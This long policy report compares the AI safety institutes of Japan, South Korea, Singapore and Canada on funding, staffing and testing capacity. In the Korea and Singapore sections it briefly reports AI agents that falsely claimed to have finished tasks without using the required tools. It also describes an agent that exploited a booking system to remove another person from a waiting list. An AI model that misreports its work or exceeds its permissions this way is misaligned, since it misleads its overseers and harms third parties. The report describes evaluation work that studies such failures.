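The ministry says the benchmarks and tools are meant to increase private investment in AI by making companies confident enough to use it. Britain did not build its institute for that purpose, though the two aims are compatible. A good test of whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Japanese would help a company sell its product and help the government protect patients. The plans' weakness is that contractors will get much of the experience of building the tests. When the contracts end, the institute will own the tools but may still have few people who know how to change them.

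### How much closer to Britain

The table compares the new funding and near-term staff target with earlier funding and staffing. It uses the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, at which Britain's initial £100 million is worth about ¥20 billion.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Money for Japan's institute | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | ¥8.8 billion (fiscal 2025 supplementary budget) |
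| Staff | 31 (April 2026) | 60 (target for fiscal 2026) |
| Britain's initial sum divided by Japan's | 53 | 2.3 |

The Japanese institute's budget grew about 23-fold, while its near-term staff target only doubled. On paper, the budget rose from a fiftieth of the UK institute's initial budget to nearly half of it.

These ratios overstate Japan's funding relative to Britain's. The £100 million was a starting sum for a taskforce in 2023, and the two Japanese sums are one-off additions from different years. Britain's annual £66 million is a more useful comparison. Japan's ¥8.8 billion is worth £44 million, two-thirds of that. If it had to cover the three years of the roadmap, it would provide about £15 million a year, less than a quarter of the British level. The 23-fold increase is also uncertain, because it leaves out regular funding. If the institute had received the whole ¥600 million for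 AI safety in fiscal 2025 on top of its ¥380 million, the increase would be about ninefold.

The new money is also very large for the number of staff. Shared among 60 people, ¥8.8 billion is about £730,000 each, compared with about £330,000 a year for each member of the British institute. Much of the money will go to contractors, laboratories and equipment rather than higher salaries, so the budget is a poor guide to how many evaluators the institute will have.

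An institute can contract for a data set with one-off money, but hiring a permanent evaluator with it is risky. The regular budget would be a better sign of lasting commitment, but it is much less impressive. In 2025, the Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of ministries' requests for fiscal 2026, included what appears to be ¥680 million for the institute and its partners to make the use of AI agents more secure. The final budget, in the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, has only ¥1.1 billion for AI governance as a whole. About ¥900 million of that is for studies under Japan's AI law and the education ministry's work on making models more transparent. The remaining ¥200 million or so could not have covered the request.

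Work on the security of AI agents then appeared in the economy ministry's January plan, which described it as being brought forward. The government probably moved it from the regular budget to the supplementary one. If so, the institute got its money sooner but lost a place in the regular budget, where funding is easier to renew. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the summary of the final budget leaves out projects for which officials could not separate AI spending from other spending.

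### Secondments, pay and steady funding

The party's committee understood that a British-style institute would need more than money, so it asked every ministry to second staff, with several from each ministry that deals with digital policy. It wanted the institute to be able to hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority and pay them more than civil servants. It also asked for regular grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, and for the Cabinet Office to become one of the institute's supervising ministries.

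Secondments were the easiest to arrange. A week after the Prime Minister's instruction, the institute had a recruitment and secondment guide ready. In mid-February 2026 the government began asking ministries for staff, with a provisional total of 13, mostly mid-ranking officials who would stay for one or two years. It hoped to have them in place between April and July. Japan's Cabinet Office set out what they would do:

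| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance, data quality and certification | 5 |
| Running the office, including budgets, contracts and personnel | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Liaison with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how AI is used, including improper uses | 1 |

None of these job descriptions includes testing a model, although the three security officials might do some. If all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and would need 16 more to reach 60. Those 16 matter most for testing ability, because the institute was looking mainly for researchers to fill its other new posts. The secondees might at least free the researchers from paperwork. The party's other reason for secondments was that every ministry needs its own experts on AI safety. An official who returns to a ministry after two years meets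 that need, but the institute then has to train a replacement.

The request for higher pay seems to have made less progress. The Cabinet Office's April plan reproduces the party's request but does not include it among the next steps. Instead, it promises an organisation in which researchers can easily take part and advance their careers. That might attract an academic who wants to spend a year on public work, but is less likely to attract an engineer with an offer from an AI company.

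Exempting staff from civil service pay would take up a small share of the new budget. For example, paying 60 people an extra ¥5 million a year each would cost ¥300 million, or about 3% of the ¥8.8 billion. The more likely obstacle is the rules, or the resentment that unequal pay can cause in an office where a third of the staff might be on loan from ministries. This supports the conditions view, at least on hiring. But the two views are hard to separate, because the institute could not have afforded many highly paid evaluators on ¥380 million even if the rules had allowed them.

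Steady funding depends partly on the law. The Cabinet Office said it could become a joint supervisor of the institute only if parliament amended the law, and it planned to consider this change and stable funding by the end of spring 2026. Joint supervision could give the institute a second source of regular grants and bring it closer to the centre of government, but it would also add a supervisor to an organisation that already complained of too many layers.

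### What had changed by late 2026

J-AISI's July 2026 overview shows three teams, down from six in March, and one of them is for evaluation and research. Evaluation had become one of the institute's main jobs, at least on paper, but an organisation chart is weak evidence of testing ability.

The overview does not give the number of staff or say whether the 13 secondees had arrived, so the April count of 31 is still the firmest figure, though it may well be out of date. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), set out in the same month, promises to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute and recruit more technical staff. The first plan had promised to double the staff, but the second plan's measures for the institute contain no staff target. Officials may have considered the roadmap sufficient, or they may not have wanted to be held to a number.

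The proposed change in supervision had not happened by July. The secretariat was still part of IPA, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, which had become a joint supervisor in April 2025. The Cabinet Office still led the policy council.

On testing, the July plan mostly describes work still to be done. The institute is to evaluate how good AI models are at hacking, and the government is to prepare environments for running evaluations. The government also wants the results to change guidelines and the work of ministries, which would give the evaluators a clearer audience than they have had so far. Nothing in the plan shows that the institute had yet built and run a demanding test of its own, so on the evidence up to July it was still mainly at level 1.

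That is not necessarily a sign of failure. The roadmap schedules construction of the test environment for fiscal 2026 and evaluations after that, including tests of whether AI can help people make chemical or biological weapons. The economy ministry's contracts also run until March 2027. If the institute could begin spending the new money in early 2026, it would have had two years of funding by early 2028. If it were still only writing guides then, that would be strong evidence against the size view, while running its own tests would support that view, especially if the pay rules had not changed.

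It is uncertain whether the funding will last that long. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) budget request from August for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), includes a new ¥100.9 billion programme to promote AI designed for particular fields. The programme covers safety and risk evaluation of high-performance AI as one of several shared technologies, but the request lists no separate amount for it. The same budget line also funds BRIDGE, the research programme that supplied the supplementary money in the economy ministry's January plan, so some of the ¥100.9 billion could reach the institute by a similar route.

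The request has no separate item for the institute among its AI projects, but it includes ¥449 million, up from ¥91 million, for the Cabinet Office's own AI policy work, including investigations under Japan's AI law and preparations for an international summit. The institute's grants come through the economy ministry, which makes its own request, so the missing item does not mean that the institute's funding will end. These figures are only requests, and the government usually settles its draft budget in late December.

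In November 2026 the government approved ¥10 billion from reserve funds to look for weaknesses in government computer systems and upgrade security equipment, according to News On Japan's *Japan Approves 10 Billion Yen in Emergency Cybersecurity Funding* (2026). There is no good reason to count this money as part of the institute's funding, although it exceeds the institute's whole supplementary budget and the subject is close to its work. The July plan separates inspections of government systems from the institute's evaluations of AI models, and the announced uses of the money match only the inspections. The institute might still be asked to advise on those inspections.

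## South Korea: few evaluators inside a large research institute

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory under the science ministry. The government planned for at least 30 staff and, tentatively, a budget of ₩10–20 billion a year. By September 2026 the institute had six technical evaluators and an annual budget of ₩8.9 billion. It had still tested dozens of models, which Japan's institute had not done with a similar budget.

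### The count of six

The business newspaper Edaily (이데일리) made the count public on 28 September 2026 in *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The headline compared South Korea's six evaluators with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The story also said the institute had far less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts.

Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, had obtained the data from the science ministry and the institute. According to 김 (2026), *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, a ZDNet Korea report from the same day, the institute's evaluation office had seven people, one of whom worked on law and standards. The other six run AI models to find out whether the models could help with a cyberattack or give out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get round their safeguards.

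The table shows the comparison as 김 reported it, with a column for what each staff figure covers.

| Country | Staff | Who is in the figure | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 | Technical evaluators only | ₩8.9 billion |
| Britain | About 200 | All staff | ₩121.6 billion |
| United States | 34, with 80 planned | Probably all staff | ₩23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, with 60 planned for 2026 | All staff | More than ₩80 billion, including supplementary money |

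The staff comparison is unfair to South Korea because only its figure counts evaluators alone. The closest British equivalent is the figure of about 100 technical staff. Japan's institute had 31 staff but was not yet running its own evaluations, so South Korea may well have had more working evaluators than Japan.

Six could also be slightly too low. Outside the evaluation office, the institute has staff who research how to prevent harm from AI, study policy and deal with foreign institutes, and some of the researchers may help build tests. Even if the true number were 12, Britain would have about eight times as many.

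The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, did not contest the figure in the remarks that 김 quoted. He told ZDNet Korea that Britain led the world in evaluation and that South Korea was strengthening its capacity to catch up. Six people would be very few for the role that *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) had described five days earlier. It reported a South Korean ambition to become a third-party evaluator, which could test American and Chinese systems if the two countries found it hard to check each other's.

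The ministry came closest to replying the following week, at a parliamentary audit on 6 October. Another governing-party lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, accused it of pressing only the accelerator on AI. The ministry would announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

### A budget below the plan

The institute's 2026 budget was 11% below the bottom of the planned range and less than half its top. Lee Jeong-heon's figure for Britain is the usual £66 million, converted to won at about ₩1,840 to the pound. At that rate, the South Korean institute had £4.8 million, about a fourteenth of the British budget.

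It also had roughly a seventeenth of Britain's technical staff, so the two institutes had similar budgets per technical employee, with South Korea's slightly higher. The comparison is rough, since some British technical staff do research other than evaluation and both budgets pay for much else. But it suggests that six evaluators is about what one should expect for ₩8.9 billion, even without any particular failure of management or recruitment.

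The 2027 budget is modestly better for safety work. The ministry proposed ₩27.4 billion for AI safety and trust, up about 36%, according to a breakdown that Lee Ju-hee obtained and the newspaper Electronic Times reported (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The institute will get only part of this, because it covers work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments as well as evaluation and red-teaming. The whole amount is less than a quarter of the British institute's annual budget.

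The same proposal had ₩6.149 trillion for AI models, computing and data, which is 224 times as much. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. The gap is widening, as 박 reported, but the ratio is a poor measure of whether safety work has enough money. It grew because South Korea is buying an enormous amount of hardware, and a good test does not cost proportionally more when a country buys more chips. The classification may also leave out some relevant work. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reported that the ministry would also develop AI models for security and technology to detect AI hacking.

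Neither breakdown has a line for the institute. If its budget rose by the same 36% as overall safety spending, it would have about ₩12 billion in 2027 and would reach the range planned in 2024. Parliament passed the budget on 2 December and kept the ministry's AI total at ₩9.4 trillion, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). We can't tell from that total how much safety work will get, because parliament could have doubled or halved safety spending, which was 0.3% of the total, without changing the rounded figure.

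In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that South Korea must not slow down on AI but needed brakes that worked (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*). He regarded speed and safety as compatible, but the institute was still waiting for most of the equipment it would need to test the models that the ministry wanted to build.

### Five servers

The institute's evaluators use five servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models. They rent two of the servers from a commercial cloud company. Such servers usually hold eight GPUs each, so the institute probably uses about 40. The ministry plans to spend ₩3.85 trillion in 2027 on 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs.

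Lee Jeong-heon's office argued that five servers were too few to properly test models without safeguards or the largest models, which have a trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That is right for models that evaluators have to run themselves. When they test a closed model over the internet, the developer's computers run it, and a few servers are enough to send prompts and score the answers. The shortage therefore matters most for open models, including those South Korean companies release, and for any version of a model too dangerous to run on an ordinary network.

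*김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), an interview for the institute's second anniversary, reports that the institute had asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that any damage a model did during a test could not spread to other systems. The institute wants to equip the facility with computers and testing tools and let South Korean companies use it too. In November this was still only a request.

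The need is likely to grow. Kim Myung-joo said that asking an AI agent a fixed list of questions reveals little about what it will do when it can use software and act on its own. Evaluators have to put the agent in a virtual environment and watch it work through a whole task. For cyberattacks, they check whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach its target. Such tests take longer and need many repetitions, so they cost more. The British institute's 32-step attack on a corporate network is one such test. Kim said evaluators now need this method but did not report a comparable South Korean result.

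### Forty-two models, few published results

The institute tested 42 models from South Korea and abroad between January 2025 and April 2026, starting within about two months of opening. In May it published a list of the models and what it had tested them for, without detailed data, according to another ZDNet Korea report, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이나연, 2026).

Forty-two models in 16 months is about one every 12 days. A team of about six could keep up that pace with automated sets of questions, but it could not have spent months on each model, as a team might when building a new test for biological weapons. Most of the evaluations were probably fairly light, though quick tests of many models can still show which deserve longer ones.

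Some of the work was more distinctive:

- The institute built its own Korean-language benchmark, which it agreed to use with OpenAI in joint tests of safety and of hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.
- With the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, it evaluated Kanana, a model from the South Korean internet company Kakao. This was the country's first published safety evaluation of an AI model.
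- It evaluated the models in the ministry's programme to develop South Korean foundation models, and took part in checks at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI systems into use.
- With Singapore's institute it tested whether AI agents leak data. Agents that were good at their tasks still mishandled sensitive information, and some claimed to have finished a job without using the tools it required.

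The Korean-language work is the best argument for an institute of this size. Kim Myung-joo said that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English, so a good score from a foreign institute may not hold for South Korean users. Under the sharing view, institutes should take on specialisms such as testing in Korean.

The institute also works on threats closer to those the British evaluators study. According to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026), staff at its office in Seongnam, near Seoul, showed reporters a platform for evaluating models, and tested models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the independent behaviour of agents. So the institute has reached level 3, at least for tests in Korean. It is much harder to judge how demanding its security tests are, because it has published so little about them.

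The institute has not shown that it is at level 4. The checks at Kakao and the National Assembly took place before the systems went into use, but they were not tests of unreleased frontier models. The institute or the ministry signed agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, yet in November Kim still described access to models before release as a problem to solve. He said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something.

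이나연 wrote that the lack of published results was also a large part of why some people in South Korea questioned what the institute was doing. People in the industry suspected that the institute was reluctant to reveal how far South Korean models lagged behind American ones. No document confirms this, but the institute does have a conflict of interest, because it belongs to a laboratory under the science ministry, which pays for the development of some of the models the institute evaluates.

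In June the institute released the report on its test with Singapore. This was in effect its first report with detailed figures and recommendations, although it replaced the models' names with letters. Kim promised to publish as much as possible from then on, unless the company concerned refused. That is an improvement, but it lets a company block the publication of a bad result.

### A place in the law

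South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the institute a firmer legal basis than an administrative decision would. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, studying policy, developing evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The institute also supports the Act's rules requiring developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce those systems' risks.

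The article lets the government fund the institute within the budget, but sets no minimum for money or staff. It also gives the institute no power over model releases. Kim Myung-joo said in November that his institute supplies evidence, while companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict what it can do. He hoped to get better access to models through diplomacy, new rules and better testing.

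There is little evidence that the legal role brought the institute more resources. In the Act's first year, the institute had less money than the government had tentatively planned before parliament passed the law. The Act may still have protected it from cuts or closure, but nobody can know what its budget would have been without the Act.

Meanwhile, the institute is taking on more work. On 12 November it and the ministry launched a group of 80 members of the public who report errors and dangerous behaviour by AI systems. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its evaluations and passes them to the companies concerned. It also plans to open a website, perhaps early in 2027, where anyone can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. These reports could be a ready source of ideas for new tests, but somebody has to read and verify them. If that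 falls to the evaluation office, it will have less time for testing.

Kim wants to ease the shortage of people by having specialist companies take on particular fields, with the institute helping them to reach an international standard. He said the institute could not do every safety evaluation itself, because judging whether a model helps someone to make a dangerous chemical takes different skills from judging whether it makes teenagers addicted. The plan is sensible, but the companies may be short of people too. Park Ji-hwan, head of ThinkforBL, told ZDNet Korea that South Korea had programmes to train AI, chip and security specialists, but no comparable programme for people who assess whether AI is reliable. His company trains such people, so he has an interest in saying this.

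### What ETRI supplied

Lee Jeong-heon blamed part of the problem on the institute's position inside ETRI, which he argued made specialists harder to hire and evaluations less independent. He called for amending the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and authority over personnel.

His point about independence is stronger than his point about hiring, given who pays for the models under test. The hiring point is plausible but unproven, because Lee's published figures do not include vacancies, rejected offers or salaries, and the size of the budget already explains most of the gap with Britain. Even if the institute controlled its ₩8.9 billion budget and could hire freely, it could not afford a hundred technical staff.

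ETRI does not seem to have made up for the small budget by lending many people or much equipment. If its researchers regularly worked on evaluations, the ministry and the safety institute would have had good reason to say so when the count of six became news. The safety institute would also have less need to rent servers from a cloud company if it could freely use ETRI's computers. This evidence is indirect, and ETRI may have given help that does not appear in the figures, such as advice from its engineers.

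The host probably helped most at the start. A new institute inside an existing laboratory can start work without first setting up its own payroll, contracts and legal status, which may be why South Korea's was testing models within weeks. Before its budget increase, Japan's institute had, on a generous estimate, about as much money as South Korea's had in 2026, but it mainly wrote guides, while South Korea's had an office whose job was to run models.

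The comparison is imperfect because the estimate for Japan combines money from two fiscal years and most of the 42 South Korean tests took place before 2026. Still, it weakens the Japanese Cabinet Office's explanation that a lack of staff and money kept its institute from testing. A few evaluators and a clear assignment were enough for South Korea to start testing, but not to test frontier models before release. Its five servers also have little capacity for the longer tests that Kim wants to run next.

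## Singapore: a research centre that already existed

Singapore made an existing laboratory its AI safety institute, whereas South Korea opened a new institute inside an existing laboratory. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) began in 2022 by working on subjects such as privacy and digital identity. In May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency responsible for Singapore's digital economy, designated it the national AI safety institute. The centre has about S$10 million a year, or nearly £6 million. Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model less than four months after the designation, and much of what made that speed possible predated the institute.

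### A grant for digital trust

In July 2021 IMDA and the National Research Foundation said they would invest S$50 million over five years in digital trust, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021). Digital trust is people's confidence that digital services are secure and reliable. In June 2022 IMDA chose NTU to set up a centre with the money. The centre was to train at least 100 people and study data sharing, digital identity and ways of evaluating whether a system can be trusted, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up 50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. Only the work on evaluating systems was close to what an AI safety institute does.

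Singapore had also just launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit for companies to show that they use AI responsibly. Ten companies had tried an early version, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). So the government had a tool for testing AI before the university centre had done any research.

IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024 (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The centre's new assignment was to test models, design safer ones, trace AI-generated content and inform policy (Digital Trust Centre, *About us*). The designation also gave Singapore an institute to represent it in the international network, which governments launched the same month.

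Much else stayed the same. Lam Kwok Yan, the cybersecurity researcher who had led the centre from the start, became executive director of the institute as well, according to SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), a conference biography. The centre also seems to have relabelled some of its existing research. Its website lists six projects and explains how each is relevant to the institute. The relevance is obvious for a project on stopping image generators from producing toxic content. Another project is on checking that a computer has done a calculation correctly even if somebody is trying to cheat, and the website explains its relevance only as "Enhance LLM", meaning large language models. That looks like a cryptography project older than the institute, although the list gives no dates.

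### Thirty names and one grant

The institute does not seem to publish a count of its staff or evaluators. The best substitute is *Our People*, the Digital Trust Centre's staff page on the university's website, which names 30 people besides the two directors. Five list AI safety among their research interests, two more list AI security or red-teaming, and another seven list blockchain or decentralised finance.

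Job titles on the page don't reliably show who tests models. One research engineer manages the centre's website and events, and a senior research engineer handles international relations. The page is also partly out of date, since it still lists a previous IMDA chief executive.

Seven is therefore a rough estimate of the number of evaluators at the university. Some of the seven may write papers without ever running a test for the institute, and colleagues who work on language models may help with testing. IMDA also has staff working on AI testing who are not listed on the page. The total is probably between five and twenty, which would put Singapore at or somewhat above South Korea's six and far below Britain's 100 or so technical staff.

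The budget is uncertain for similar reasons. The usual figure of S$10 million a year is about 9% of the British institute's budget and slightly more than South Korea's institute had in 2026. But the Singaporean grant also pays for work that has little to do with AI safety. The 2026 papers in the Digital Trust Centre's *Our Publications* include one on biometric login and another on encryption for wireless services. The figure also leaves out whatever IMDA spends on AI Verify, policy and diplomacy, so Singapore's spending on its institute's work could be well above or below S$10 million.

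The institute's website still lists the 2022 grant as the centre's funding, so the new title probably brought the university little extra money. The five-year grant began on 1 October 2022, so it should run out in September 2027. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations could not establish how much of it was left. Singapore's government does at least take AI seriously. In February 2026 it set up a National AI Council chaired by the Prime Minister, according to its *NAIS update*, a revision of the national AI strategy.

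### The university and the agency

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes IMDA as the "overall government agency" for the institute. IMDA sets policy and deals with other governments, while the Digital Trust Centre does the technical work in partnership with it. Because both belong to the institute, it is hard to say which deserves credit for a particular test.

The software comes mostly from the government side. AI Verify now has its own foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that sets AI standards with companies. A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on large language models. *Singapore rolls out toolkit to test generative AI safety* (Abdullah, 2024) reported that the government announced it on 31 May 2024, nine days after the designation. Work on it must have begun before the designation, so the institute inherited this toolkit too. According to the Singapore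 AI Safety Institute's *Our Work*, the institute has since adapted both tools to its own needs and used Moonshot to test agents in several languages.

This arrangement avoids one of Japan's problems, a lack of control over the partner laboratories. IMDA helps fund the Digital Trust Centre, and IMDA's chief executive has co-chaired what appears to be the centre's governing board. IMDA is therefore much better placed than Japan's institute to request a particular test, though the university's researchers still have other projects.

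The drawback is that IMDA's roles could conflict, because it promotes the digital industry and also regulates telecommunications and media. Its regulatory role could make developers wary, although Microsoft signed an agreement with it on testing. A more likely problem is that IMDA wants companies to use AI. Its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said the objective of its newest safety measures was to "help organisations adopt AI with greater confidence". That aim gives IMDA good reason to find faults in a company's chatbot, but less reason to look for evidence that a model is too dangerous to release.

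### How a company tests an agent

Singapore's newest testing guide, for AI agents, came out in October 2026. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation developed it in consultation with the AI Safety Institute, other government agencies and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Its method has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

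At the launch, Ng mentioned an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A company that wanted to catch this fault before releasing such an agent could use the four steps as follows:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists the agent's tools, the data it can see and the actions it may take. A booking agent has to be able to change its own customer's bookings, so one risk is that it changes another customer's.
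2. **Design the tests.** The company writes tasks that might bring out the fault. It could set up a copy of the booking system with a full class and a waiting list, then tell the agent to get its customer a place.
3. **Analyse the results and the logs.** The tester checks whether the agent got the right result and how it did so. If the customer now has a place, a test of the outcome alone would count as a success. The log would show that the agent had deleted another person's entry without permission.
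4. **Monitor and retest.** The company fixes the fault, runs the tests again and keeps watching the agent in use, because a new version of the model or the booking system could bring the fault back.

The company gets a record of what its agent did wrong and whether the safeguards worked. This should be useful to the company but would be hard to compare with another company's results, because each company designs tests for its own product. In Britain's 32-step network attack, several models get the same task, so evaluators can compare them.

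### Many tests of applications, few of dangerous capabilities

Like the agent guide, most of Singapore's projects in 2025 and 2026 help companies test products they already use or plan to release. In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired testing firms with organisations using generative AI so that each firm could test a real application. The organisers wanted to draw general lessons about what to test and how, according to *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* adds that the pilot was meant to help the market for independent AI testing grow.

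The government has continued to build that market. In January 2026 it released a guide for testing chatbots and other applications of language models, and in May it announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. The first five firms qualified in October after checks on their technical skill, track record and finances. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only certain kinds of test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommended similar work for the British institute.

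The institute's own tests are mostly about languages and agents:

- With Japan, it worked on translating safety benchmarks and published a report in February 2025 on language models in ten linguistic settings. Resaro's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, from a testing firm that later received accreditation, lists the report among that month's announcements.
- With Canada, it studied whether models that score other models' answers are consistent across languages. If such a judge is more lenient in Malay than in English, the model under test will look safer in Malay than it is.
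- With South Korea, it ran the test of whether agents leak data.

These are sensible choices for a small institute in a country with four official languages. The institute also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI or leave too much of their thinking to it. Singapore's best-known contribution in 2025 was probably the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that over 100 experts from 11 countries helped to produce, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*. Researchers can use the list to decide what to work on, but not to test AI systems.

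The institute's two main areas of testing don't cover whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. When Anthropic's Mythos raised concerns about hacking in April 2026, Singapore's public response was mostly about defence. The Cyber Security Agency told companies to fix serious weaknesses in their software. In October IMDA set up a taskforce of more than 20 experts to help telecommunications and media companies resist attacks that use AI. It should publish guidelines in the first half of 2027. Neither measure helps the government assess how capable the next model will be.

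The government has tried to get more direct access to AI models. In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to look for ways to give Singapore access to frontier models for testing, according to Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. Microsoft is not a leading developer of such models, but it sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. In October the digital ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers model evaluation and incident response, among other things, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026).

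On the day of the signing, however, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, Michael Sellitto, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had led a US$30 billion investment in the company eight months earlier, so a state's investment in a developer evidently does not guarantee its government early access.

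The institute is therefore at level 3, since it builds and runs its own tests. This counts IMDA's tools as the institute's own, which is reasonable because IMDA is part of it. There is no good evidence that the institute has reached level 4. Its early red-teaming of a frontier model doesn't prove that it has, because a team can red-team a model that is already on sale.

### When did Singapore start?

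In a September 2024 briefing, the Centre for Future Generations claimed that Singapore had been fast, and used this to show that an institute built from an existing body need not start slowly. But the briefing also dates Singapore's institute from June 2022 and traces its approach to 2019, while CSIS dates the institute from early 2024. The table shows the time from each of five possible starting dates to two early results.

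| Starting date | What happened | Months until September 2024, by when Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model | Months until the ten-language report of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | IMDA and the research foundation promised S$50 million | 38 | 43 |
| June 2022 | A minister announced the centre | 27 | 32 |
| October 2022 | The grant began | 23 | 28 |
| November 2022 | The centre opened, by its director's account | 22 | 27 |
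| May 2024 | IMDA designated the centre as the institute | Under 4 | 9 |

The director's date comes from the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*.

Counting Singapore's progress from May 2024 makes a comparison with Britain misleading, because the institute already had a director, researchers, a grant and testing software when it was designated that month. The September briefing gives no date for the red-teaming, which may also have taken place before the designation. A fair comparison also counts Britain's progress from April 2023, when the taskforce got its money, rather than from November, when the institute opened. Britain had published evaluations of AI models within about 16 months of getting that money.

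The equivalent date for Singapore is 2022, when its centre was funded. The centre then took about two years to reach a similar point, somewhat longer than Britain took. Counting from 2022 is a little harsh on Singapore, because nobody had asked the centre to test frontier models then, and ChatGPT did not come out until the end of that November. But 2022 is still the better starting date, because the comparison with the UK then includes the time both countries spent hiring and building tools.

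Comparing the two institutes on the same dates avoids the problem of the starting date. By September 2024 both countries had tested frontier models, but Britain had also published results and hired several prominent researchers. By late 2026 Britain was testing some models before their release, and Singapore was not known to be doing so. Singapore was not ahead of Britain at either point, though it had spent far less.

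South Korea's institute has a stronger claim to having moved quickly. It also had help from a host laboratory, but its start date is clear, and it was testing models about two months later.

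## Canada: an institute that funds outside research

Canada's government promised C$50 million for an AI safety institute in its April 2024 budget and launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute that November. It set the institute up as an office in a ministry, whereas Singapore had made a university centre that already employed researchers its institute. The government gave more than half of the money to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that brings together researchers from universities and institutes. By March 2026 CIFAR had funded at least 16 projects, but it is much less clear whether the government can get a new model tested when it needs to.

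### Dividing C$50 million

Hemmadi's *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024) reports that François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, first showed interest in an institute at the Bletchley summit. Canada launched the institute a year later, on 12 November 2024, about a week before the international network's first meeting. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives the initial budget as C$50 million over five years. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, shows that this is the same money promised in April. It comes to C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget.

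CIFAR's share is C$27 million. Hemmadi reported the figure at the launch, and Davidson (2026) confirms it in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, an article on CIFAR's website. That leaves C$23 million for the office and the National Research Council (NRC), the government's main research organisation. The government does not seem to have published how the two divide it.

The remaining C$4.6 million a year puts a rough ceiling on staff. If an employee costs C$150,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, that would pay for about 30 people, with nothing left for computing or contracts. The true number is probably well below that. But National Research Council Canada, which reported about 3,400 full-time staff and C$1.5 billion of spending in 2024–25, could lend people at its own expense.

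CIFAR's awards are easier to follow:

| Announced | Awards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten Catalyst Grants | C$1 million |
| November 2025 | Two Solution Networks | About C$1.4 million |
| February 2026 | Four grants under the UK-led Alignment Project | C$1 million |
| March 2026 | Research on the social and technical problems of AI safety | More than C$1 million |

The figure for the networks is an estimate. Davidson puts all awards in 2025 at C$2.4 million, and the ten grants account for C$1 million of that.

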